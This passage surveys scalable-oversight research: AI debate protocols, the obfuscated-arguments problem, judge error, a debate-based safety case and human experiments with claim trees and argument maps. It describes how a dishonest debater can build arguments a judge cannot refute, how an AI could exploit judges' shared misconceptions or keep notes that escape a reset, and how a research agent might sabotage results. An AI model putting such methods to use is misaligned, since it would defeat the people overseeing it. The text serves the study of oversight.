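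The third assumption is that the question can be decomposed, and some questions can't. If nobody counted the lorries that crossed the bridge on its opening day, a true number exists but no argument could establish it. The best answer then is that nobody knows, and Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who say so and can justify it.

Questions involving chance are harder. Suppose Alice has to describe a typical series of 20 coin tosses and says that all of them came up heads. No single toss looks wrong, so Bob can't point to a faulty step, but the chance of the whole series is about one in a million. He could object to the series as a whole here, but in a complicated simulation of an economy, there may be no obvious pattern to point out. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

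Evidence that adds up gradually causes a similar difficulty. Ten weak clues can make a strong case, and refuting one of them shouldn't decide the debate. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the other debater has overstated it. They don't know whether this would work in general.

Debaters may also be able to break down a question in several ways, some of them misleading. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack this breakdown than when they presented their own case. The researchers therefore changed the rules to require both debaters to make a case and let each attack the other's.

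### Doing without an opponent

If no debater is trustworthy, the judge can sometimes check claims at random. Chen, Kalai and Xi proved that this can work for robust computations, whose results stay the same even if a small fraction of the underlying judgements are wrong. For example, suppose a false conclusion would require more than 10% of the judgements to be wrong. Checking 44 at random would then catch at least one error 99% of the time, whether there were 1,000 judgements or a million. But if all 1,000 had to be correct and only one was wrong, 44 checks would find it just 4.4% of the time. Low sensitivity to individual errors therefore matters even more when there is no opponent to point them out.

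The judge must also stop the AI system from changing its account to suit each question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) does this by restoring the system to a saved state before each question, so it can't remember what the judge has already asked. The paper tests the method on computations that made up to 67 million calls to a small image classifier, which stood in for human judgement. The judge typically needed about 76 of those calls. The guarantee fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

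## Theory: false arguments that nobody can refute, and judges who err

Irving and colleagues' proofs assume that Bob can find any flaw in Alice's argument. When researchers at OpenAI had people debate physics questions, honest debaters often knew that their opponent's answer was wrong but couldn't find the flaw in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020) and said they had no fix for it.

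### Why "one of these steps is wrong" isn't enough

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors quickly. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. She picks a number X and says there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob knows at least one of these statements is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could find a factor by halving the range about 1,000 times.

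In the prime-counting debate, Bob knew the true count for each half, so he could narrow the error down to a single number. Here he knows only that Alice's conclusion is wrong. Questioning her won't help either, because she doesn't know where the error is.

Bob can make his own argument that a reliable test shows the number isn't prime. But Alice can copy his complaint and say there must be a mistake somewhere in his proof that the test is reliable. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists one of the steps is wrong. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, and so is almost every step in Alice's.

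Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a real judge. Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking his proof, so the failure to find a mistake in Alice's argument means little. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because honest arguments were also long and many of their steps had to hold. Two honest trees already had about 30 claims each when the researchers had finished less than half of them. In one of them, the debaters' largest disagreement about a claim at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is hard for a non-specialist.

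These arguments are also easy to produce. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. She asserts both A and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. She can split each assertion in the same way, which gives four assertions with one error. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 assertions and still only one error, so checking one assertion at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

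An expert could try to explain why the whole argument looks suspicious, but Barnes and Christiano worried that the expert's reasons would be hard to defend. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy, without being able to prove it to a judge who hasn't. Barnes and Christiano also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their experience shows that the problem arises in practice, but not how often it would arise with other subjects or with AI debaters, which might be better than people at both finding flaws and hiding them.

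Amplification has the same problem even though it has no dishonest opponent. A person splitting up a question might ask whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X. The AI system can't work this out but may give a plausible answer anyway, and the mistake then passes up the tree. Barnes and Christiano see no general way to distinguish this tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

They concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably uncover a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. This holds if the argument is short, or if it takes many errors to overturn its conclusion. Researchers have since designed protocols around both conditions.

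### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* applies cross-examination to arguments that are short enough to write out in steps a person could check. Alice can no longer assert that RSA-2048 has no factor below X, because she would have to show the work for every candidate, and there are far too many. Bob can check every step she writes, so he will find any flaw.

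An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than working through the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge consults people a fixed number of times, no matter how long the argument is.

But this works only for problems where the debaters can write out the full argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a program. The system would have to document how and why every part worked, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original form of debate, it would have to defend only the parts its opponent questioned.

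### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

To keep that advantage, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave Bob an easier job. He estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then chooses one sub-claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose a bridge has ten sections, and both debaters know from a vibration test that exactly one is cracked, but not which one. Alice claims that all ten are sound. Under the original rules, Bob has to guess which section to challenge, and he will be wrong nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, he can say that each section is 90% likely to be sound and that exactly one is cracked.

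Alice now has to bet against these odds. If she bets that 90% is too low for a section, she gains 0.1 points when the section is sound and loses 0.9 points when it is cracked. The first outcome is nine times as likely as the second, so on average she gains nothing. Betting that 90% is too high does no better. She can expect to gain points only if she knows something about where the crack is that Bob's odds don't reflect.

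Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always use little more computation than Alice to find odds that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. Alice also earns points at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's odds on the root claim. If she can't tell those odds from the truth, her best strategy is to answer correctly.

An honest Alice must also be able to beat a dishonest Bob. Suppose all ten sections are sound but Bob says the bridge is unsafe. When Alice splits her claim, Bob might give odds that imply the bridge is safe. This contradicts his earlier estimate, and Alice gains points for pointing this out. Otherwise he has to give false odds for at least one section, and Alice pursues that section until they reach a claim the judge can check. The points at stake increase with each round, so what she wins at the end outweighs anything she lost earlier.

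This can fail if the tree is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose the bridge is safe only if all 100 of its sections are sound, and they are. Bob says that each one is 99% likely to be sound, but that exactly one isn't. Each of his figures is off by just one percentage point, so Alice gains very little by correcting any of them. Yet together his answers imply, falsely, that the bridge is unsafe. The protocol therefore rewards an honest Alice only if she can find a stable decomposition. Otherwise, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because Bob can still win against false claims on average when the decomposition is unstable.

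The result has other limitations. The proof's limit on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a split, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training him several times for every change to her. They also had to correct their main theorem because three researchers, who later became co-authors, found that the original definition of stability was wrong. A July 2026 version fixes the definition.

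### Sensitivity and the 99 papers

Li and colleagues' protocol handles the same kinds of problem more simply. Bob can pick at random which of Alice's sub-claims to pursue, so he doesn't need to know which one is wrong.

Their example is a statistical assumption that most published papers must support. Suppose there are 99 papers, so a majority is 50, and Alice says that 66 support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of picking one of her errors. Ten random checks would find at least one error about 95% of the time.

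If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error is enough to overturn the majority. Checking one paper at random has only a 2% chance of finding that error, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Instead, he can object that the claim is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

She loses even if all 50 papers do support the assumption. Li and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on every one of many uncertain judgements. That seems right for a literature that is almost evenly split. The rule does more harm when the answer to a question does depend on one fact.

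They measure sensitivity with a number, ρ (rho). If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a sub-claim she is wrong about. When some sub-claims matter more than others, he picks those more often, and a standard calculation gives the best probabilities. The table shows how much ρ varies for a tree with 99 sub-claims.

| Aggregation rule | What Alice says | Fewest errors if her conclusion is false | Bob's chance of picking an error | Approximate ρ |
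|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one must hold | One named sub-claim holds | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Majority | All 99 hold | 50 | 51% | 2 |
| Majority | 66 hold | 17 | 26% | 4 |
| Majority | 50 hold | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All must hold | All 99 hold | 1 | 1% | 99 |

In a deeper tree, Bob has to pick an error at every level. With three levels and a ρ of 4 at each, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. About 190 separate debates would therefore catch a false root claim 95% of the time, far fewer than the 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom of the full tree. But the number of debates needed still grows quickly with depth. With ten levels, Bob's minimum chance falls to 1 in 4¹⁰, which is less than one in a million.

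Trees in which all sub-claims must hold are the most fragile, because a single error makes the main claim fail and the tree's structure doesn't show where the error is. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims over three levels, Bob's chance of reaching the error by picking at random could be as low as 1 in 970,299, so random picking takes as much work as checking every claim. Long mathematical proofs have this form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical sub-claims to proof-checking software and use debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

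Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Take a three-level tree in which ρ is at least 4 at every split and all the questions at the bottom are different. To be right 95% of the time about both true and false root claims, Bob and the judge together would need at least 58 judgements (0.9 × 64). With fewer, the errors can always be placed where Bob and the judge are unlikely to look.

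This matches what Li and colleagues' protocol requires, apart from a constant factor, so choosing sub-claims more cleverly won't remove the growth with depth. They suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or some knowledge of how human judgement works, but nobody has yet shown how.

### When judges make independent mistakes

These results assume that the judge is always right about the final claim in a debate. Even rare mistakes matter when debates are repeated. Suppose Alice's root claim is true, but the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims. If Alice has to win all 190 debates, her chance of succeeding is about 15%. Having other judges review each rejection would help a great deal, provided they don't make the same mistakes.

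A judge who checks every step of an argument has the same problem as the bridge inspector. At 90% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 20 steps right is only 12%. If five such judges assess each step independently and the majority decides, the majority will be right about each step 99.1% of the time, and about all 20 steps 84% of the time. With nine judges per step, the chance of getting all 20 right rises to 98%, but this requires 180 judgements instead of 20.

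*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* includes this kind of variation in its model of debate. In its example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clear flaws. One debater, Alice, estimates that 75% of people would say a certain study has such a flaw. If the other debater, Bob, objects, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

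Small errors in these estimates can still add up. In the worst case, a shift of 0.1 percentage points at each of 1,000 steps can completely change the final answer. The theorem therefore covers only computations that limit how far such shifts can spread, which is another form of stability. It also requires very precise estimates. Even if a shift in human opinion can change the final probability by no more than the size of the shift, the protocol as written needs about 20 million judgements to settle one dispute. The theorem guarantees that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but a practical version would need far fewer judgements.

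*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a clearer account of the trade-off. In its model, one person questions one AI system and accepts the system's claim only after it has passed enough checks. For each round, the paper uses one limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and another on the chance that the person makes a mistake in performing the check.

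Suppose a correct check lets a false claim through half the time, and the person carries out 99% of checks correctly. In the worst case, every incorrect check also lets the false claim through. A false claim then has a 50.5% chance of passing one check, or 1 − (0.99 × 0.5), and a 3.3% chance of passing five. A true claim is sure to pass only if the AI system gives an adequate answer and the person checks it correctly every time. If the system also gives an adequate answer 99% of the time, a true claim has at least a 90% chance of passing all five checks.

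Adding checks makes both true and false claims less likely to pass. With ten checks, a false claim has only a 0.1% chance of acceptance, but a true claim's guaranteed chance falls to 82%. If the person carries out only 90% of checks correctly, no number of checks works well. After five checks, a false claim still has a 5% chance of acceptance, while a true claim is guaranteed only a 56% chance.

The paper's example of a conference schedule shows again how hard it is to check a claim when every part must hold. The schedule has 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once, and the organiser checks them at random. If only one requirement fails and the organiser gets 90% of checks right, they need more than 300 checks to reduce the chance of accepting the schedule to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss the problem 1% of the time,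 if the organiser's mistakes were independent.

Splitting a review into smaller checks can still help if each check becomes much easier. The paper compares two ways for a person to check the product of two tables of numbers, which are doing the full multiplication and running five quick random tests on the answer. Under its assumptions, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is up to 6.2% with the full multiplication and 3.3% with the five tests. But if the full multiplication is half as mentally demanding as the paper assumes, the 6.2% falls to 3.4% and the tests have almost no advantage. The result depends on how often people make mistakes on large and small checks, for which the paper has no measurements.

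### When judges share the same mistakes

Adding judges can't correct an error that they all make, as with the crowd that underestimated the number of Roman emperors. Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time, as before, but half of these errors come from a misconception that everyone shares. However many people judge each step, the majority will be right at most 95% of the time. Their chance of getting all 20 steps right is then at most 36%, compared with 98% for nine judges whose errors are independent.

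Theorists have made less progress on this kind of error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether debate can work when judges are wrong about some set of questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* avoids the issue by assuming a minimum success rate that holds whatever the AI system says. A high average success rate across people or tasks wouldn't establish that minimum, because people could do well on most questions and almost always fail on a few. If judges reliably make the same mistake, an AI system rewarded for persuading them could learn to exploit it.

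Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show where this leaves the argument for using debate in a real company. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It depends on four claims:

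1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. Playing well means giving correct answers in nearly all cases.
3. The agent's error rate will stay low while the company uses it, because debate training continues.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

To support the last claim, the agent works in a sealed data centre, which the company resets after each task. The agent sends out something like a research paper, and the company uses it only if it passes several further debates. These debates should catch errors that one judge happens to miss, but if all the judges share a misconception, the paper could pass every debate.

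The judge matters most in the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal but impractical process in which a judge rules on every branch of the tree. Even if debate reaches the same answers, they will be only as good as the judgements in that process, so if judges are systematically wrong about some question, a perfect debate protocol will reproduce their mistake.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. Their plan uses an AI model to imitate human judges, so people's judgements must be close enough to the truth, and the model's judgements must be close enough to people's. They suggest testing people in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers. But people who judge mathematics well may do worse on questions without known answers,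 and nobody knows how low the rate of systematic error has to be.

The judges could also miss inconsistencies between branches. One part of a safety argument might use "heavy lorry" to mean anything over 20 tonnes, while another uses it to mean anything over 40. A judge who sees only one claim at the bottom of the tree could not notice the mismatch. Cross-examination can expose it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine the two.

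Correct verdicts alone also don't ensure safety. As Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present, in what order and how to frame them.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. It would need good human judgement, a way to show that the agent isn't holding back its best strategies during training, and a protocol that deals with obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate and the protocol from Li and colleagues make progress on obfuscated arguments, at least where stable decompositions exist. But better theory won't show how accurate human judges are, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. Their suggestions include giving judges better tools, choosing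 judges more carefully, and letting debaters block kinds of claim that people tend to get wrong.

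## Experiments in which people judged an argument piece by piece

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched depends on how accurately people judge small parts of an argument. Ought published the most direct early test of this, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in January 2020. The arguments were short and were about film reviews, but each judge was meant to see only one step.

### Ought's claim trees

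An Ought employee read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The employee had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false, and Ought treated this opinion as the correct answer. The employee then wrote sub-claims in support of the root claim, even if it was false, and placed short quotes from the review under each one. A second person who had read the review added quotes to rebut the argument.

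The judges worked without the review. Some saw one sub-claim with the quotes for and against it and estimated how likely the sub-claim was to be true. Others saw the root claim and its sub-claims and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the sub-claims were true. A tree counted as true only if every step passed.

Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes and rebuttal quotes. Depth 2 added the layer of sub-claims, which gave an average of 4.2 steps per tree. Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. At least four people judged each step.

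Ought used two settings to turn these estimates into a verdict. One was a percentile, which determined whether to use a low, middling or high estimate from those the judges gave for a step. The other was the threshold that this estimate had to reach. Ought chose both after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%. Recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

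| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, best settings | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1, best settings | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2, best settings | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2, other settings | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2, other settings | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%, so the trees helped the judges only a little. When the judges saw only the root claim (depth 0), they were guessing. Under the best settings at that depth, only two claims were accepted, and when Ought asked people to say directly whether each claim was true, they answered correctly for 20 of 51.

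The last two rows are the main reason for caution, because with those settings 40% of the claims the method accepted were false, and accuracy was close to what rejecting every claim would achieve. Someone supervising an AI would have to choose the settings before knowing the answers, perhaps by tuning them on similar questions that experts had already settled. Ought didn't test whether its best settings would work on new trees.

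The experiment also doesn't show that sub-claims helped. The best settings gave 34 correct verdicts out of 49 at depth 2 and 33 out of 51 at depth 1, where Ought's figures include two extra trees. Some judges at depth 2 had more text to read, which should have given depth 2 an advantage. Ought concluded that it could not tell whether accuracy differed between the two depths.

The best settings at depth 2 relied on roughly the lowest estimate for each step. One sceptical judge could therefore make a tree fail, whether that judge had spotted a flaw the others missed or had misread a quote. Requiring every step to pass makes such misreadings more harmful. If each step of a true tree had an independent 81% chance of passing, a tree with 4.2 steps would pass about 42% of the time, which matches the recall Ought found.

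### Why the judges made mistakes

Under the 25th-percentile setting, Ought counted nine false claims that passed and twelve true claims that failed. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims.

One root claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Neither shows that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the political statement in particular, though both sound relevant. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

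Mechanics similarly overlooked the missing branches of a fault tree, but here an opponent was there to object. However, rebuttals had to be quotes from the review, and it contained no quote the opponent could use to point out that evidence was missing. Ought proposed letting the opponent write claims as well.

The difficulty of individual steps also contributed to eight of the nine errors. Judges had to weigh a quote against a rebuttal or notice a fine point of wording. Splitting an argument made each piece shorter, but not always much easier to judge.

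Short quotes also lost their context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review showed that they were immature adults, one a college graduate, but these clues were scattered and hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. True claims could be hard to support for the same reason. A critic may spend a paragraph describing scenes that make a film sound good without saying that it is good, and no single sentence from that paragraph will convince a judge.

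Better preparation would have avoided some of the errors. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve rejections of true claims, and three of the nine "false" root claims that passed were not clearly false. An AI system might write trees with fewer mistakes than Ought's employees did. But if it had an incentive to mislead the judges, it could also deliberately produce arguments like the one about the Chinese ban.

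The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even when the claim was false. People who see a claim with some evidence under it seem inclined to believe it. Ought also acknowledged that the employees who chose the claims knew the experiment's purpose and picked ones that suited small trees, that some judges saw more than one step of the same tree, and that the instructions changed slightly along the way. Ought hoped that later experiments would show accuracy rising as trees got deeper, and that trees with five levels could eventually settle claims about whole collections of books.

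### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI soon tried decomposition on whole books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. This is a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task.

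People trained the model by writing summaries and by comparing pairs of summaries the model had written. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, which together is over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. The shorter tasks let people train the model on books they had never read.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, as human-written summaries sometimes did. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They often read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* didn't mention that he had been president.

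Complete summaries were rated lower than any of the individual tasks, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary. For example, in *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand in a dance. The model saw only a short passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". The people who checked the next level up saw this summary instead of the passage. Wu and colleagues had told them to judge only whether the new summary was faithful to its input, so one that accurately repeated the mistake could get full marks.

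The researchers considered letting people consult the original text, which might have caught such errors, but the model could read only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time and this change would have complicated the work. Even with access to the original, people might miss a theme that builds up through details too minor to mention in any chapter summary, such as slowly growing resentment. They could miss a safety problem in the same way if its signs were spread thinly across a long project.

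Later work has tried to fix both weaknesses. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tests methods that bring back source text at the higher levels. OpenAI trained models to write critiques that would help the human reviewers. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that the critiques helped people find more flaws in AI answers, mostly minor but some serious.

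*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extended the idea by having people judge critiques of critiques. In one test with Chinese university-entrance maths questions, an AI model answered 46% correctly. People who critiqued its answers were right 53% of the time, and those who assessed the model's critiques were right 56% of the time. The gain from the extra level was small. People at each level could also read the AI's earlier work, so the comparison doesn't show that they could have solved the problems better than the AI on their own.

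### Finding the faulty step when the answer is known

Ought turned to software that answers questions about research papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software's developers split a question into steps for a language model, compared the output with correct answers, found the step that had failed, and split or rewrote that step. They built a visual tool for browsing the tree of steps.

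Accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial rose from 25% to 65%, although the test included only 20 trials. Accuracy at reporting how well patients stuck to their treatment rose from 53% to 70%, and accuracy on questions about language-processing papers rose from 38% to 69%. The tree made errors easy to locate. In one version, the software's output wrongly stated 51 times that a paper didn't mention whether patients stuck to their treatment, and all 51 errors came from the step that selected which paragraph to read.

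This shows that visible steps help a developer who already has the right answer. An overseer of a more capable system would not have that answer and, like Ought's judges, would need to recognise a bad step from the step alone. The project also suggests that how sensible a decomposition looks can be a poor guide to how well it works. The developers modelled one branch on how they identified placebos, by listing the groups in each trial, but almost all of the improvement came from a cruder branch that checked every paragraph.

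Reppert and colleagues predicted that, without better tools, training on final results would eventually far outperform building systems from steps that people can follow. Reasoning models that write out their own steps have since become common. Their reasoning can run to many pages, and much of the recent work on human checking redraws it so that people can follow it.

### Does a diagram help people catch errors?

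Several small studies suggest that people like such displays. *ReTrace* (2025) found that 18 participants understood a model's reasoning better, with less effort, when software organised it into an interactive diagram. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a display that also marks suspected errors, and 16 users said in interviews that it helped them find faulty steps.

The advantage may be smaller when the alternative is also organised. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) gave 18 graduate students the reasoning of four AI models as a combined graph, as separate attempts with a vote tally, or as a debate transcript. The students answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly with either the graph or the vote tally, and 79% with the transcript. The graph took less effort than the vote tally. However, the comprehension questions tested whether students understood the reasoning, which is different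 from knowing whether it was right.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 students to check solutions to school maths problems for errors. Students who saw the steps as a graph judged 85.6% of solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those who saw plain text. They also identified the faulty step more often (85.2% versus 66.1%).

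However, nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether graphs make people reject good reasoning. The figures for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because students couldn't locate the error just by being suspicious. But it isn't clear that the graph was responsible for these results. Students did almost as well with interactive versions of the text and of computer-style code, and the differences between the three formats weren't statistically significant. All three included a summary of the problem and matching colours for each quantity. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and response time, which is probably a copying mistake.

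### Graphionale: the same reasoning as text or as a map

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better-controlled comparison in *GRAPHIONALE*. An AI model wrote an argument map for each problem, with premises, intermediate conclusions, and links for support and objection. Some participants saw the map, and others saw the same content as organised text with headings and bullet points. The 204 participants first answered each problem without help, then read the AI's reasoning and gave a final answer. Each person saw 15 problems, five of which came with reasoning for a wrong answer.

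Half of the experiment used verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. On hard puzzles, the map reduced over-trust, the share of wrong AI answers that people followed, by about 20 percentage points. It also increased the share of wrong answers that people corrected by about 18 points. Each person saw only four hard problems with faulty reasoning, so people who read the maps followed roughly one fewer wrong answer each. On easy puzzles, the map made no clear difference.

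The other half used visual puzzles, in which people chose the picture that completed a pattern. The map made judgments worse on both easy and hard problems. With the map, people rejected correct reasoning about 19 points more often and corrected wrong reasoning about 23 points less often. They also spent 28 seconds on each problem, compared with 37 without it.

Wang and colleagues think a map helps when its structure matches the problem. In a logic puzzle, each box can hold one inference to check, but in a visual puzzle the reader has to translate the text back into shapes. Several participants asked for highlights on the pictures instead. The researchers also suggest that the map gave people a false sense of understanding. This may have contributed, but it doesn't easily explain why people rejected more of the correct reasoning. It seems simpler to suppose that people had trouble connecting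 the map to the pictures.

In both halves, people gave higher ratings to the format that worked less well for them. Those with verbal puzzles rated the map less satisfying and harder to use than the text, while those with visual puzzles rated it more helpful and engaging. Each participant saw only one format, so nobody compared the two directly. Even so, a company that chose its review software by asking reviewers what they liked could easily pick the less effective option.

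The benefit on verbal puzzles went mostly to people who said they enjoyed thinking hard. Across the experiment, maps reduced over-trust more for these people but also increased under-trust more, so some of the improvement may have come from general suspicion. The puzzles also had definite answers that people could work out given enough time. The faulty reasoning defended a wrong answer that the researchers had picked at random, which is probably easier to detect than an error chosen by a system trying to deceive.

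### When people see the evidence but don't use it

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes software that splits an AI answer about research papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. When using the software, participants said they trusted the AI less, but they relied on its answers about as much as before. The experiment had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a modest change in reliance.

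In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong AI answers and more on correct ones when the answers came with sources. A source lets readers check a claim against something the AI system didn't write, which a diagram of the system's own reasoning can't do.

AI agents that carry out long tasks are harder to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies, which found that people who read a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with important effects. Displays that focused on the steps gave people useful context, but could also encourage them to rely on the agent too much. A list of sensible-looking steps may reassure a reader who hasn't checked any of them closely.

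Requiring people to check every step can demand too much of their attention. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), which turns a model's reasoning into a tree that users can edit, first had users confirm each item before the model went on. This proved too demanding, so the revised design stopped only where the model needed information from the user. That makes sense for an assistant, but it lets the model determine which steps a person should check.

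### Tidy maps of bad arguments

In the Italian argument-map trials, moderators spent many hours keeping posts in the right form. AI systems can now do most of this work. Wang and colleagues had two people inspect 180 AI-built maps and found only five structural faults, all unnecessary links in logic puzzles. The researchers had already refined their instructions to the model, so a first attempt at writing such instructions might produce maps with more faults.

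AI systems are also good at mapping arguments that people have written. Two reviewers gave the maps in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) an average of 2.96 out of 3 for including the main points of a text and 2.92 for adding nothing that wasn't in it.

Good structure is weak evidence that an argument is sound. Of the 60 Graphionale maps that presented arguments for wrong answers, half contained a false conclusion drawn from valid evidence, 26 contained false or invented evidence, and 10 left out something essential. These flaws were almost absent from the maps for correct answers, so a careful reader could in principle tell the two apart. However, 10 of the 120 maps for correct answers included details that nobody could reliably verify from the picture, which would make a sound argument harder to trust.

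Software can do all the structural checks. Bąba (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, found that an AI reviewer caught nearly all structural defects, including circular support, where a claim ends up as evidence for itself. But the reviewer objected to almost one in ten correct graphs and sometimes changed its verdict on the same graph. An ordinary program can check for such defects exactly and much faster. Bąba recommends using programs first, then AI reviewers, then debate for uncertain cases, and human judgment for whatever is left. People would then have more time to judge the content, where Ought's judges had most of their trouble.

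### What professionals found lacking

Professionals may need more from an argument map than puzzle-solvers do. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed their system to a lawyer, an immunologist, a consultant and a business executive. The system extracts arguments from documents and divides them into six parts, following a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: the claim, the evidence, the assumption that makes the evidence relevant, the support for that assumption, limits on the claim, and rebuttals. The system can propose additions, but only the user can accept them.

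The four experts recognised these parts in their own work and liked being able to trace each one to its source. Their main complaint was about the weight of evidence, which a map leaves out if it marks each item only as "for" or "against". The lawyer said that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs any number of lower-court rulings, and the immunologist gave less weight to papers that had not been peer reviewed. The consultant needed to know whether a diagram from 2019 still applied to a text from 2026.

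One of the researchers' demonstrations shows how serious the loss can be. They used GroundWork to examine the claim that a redesigned cancer drug improves patients' outcomes when doctors add it to an existing treatment. The system found 16 pieces of evidence for the claim and four against. But 12 of the 16 came from studies in mice, while the evidence against included a large trial in which the drug had not helped patients. A majority rule would have passed the claim. The argument depended on the assumption that results in mice carry over to people, which none of the documents stated. GroundWork marked this assumption as inferred, so the user could question it.

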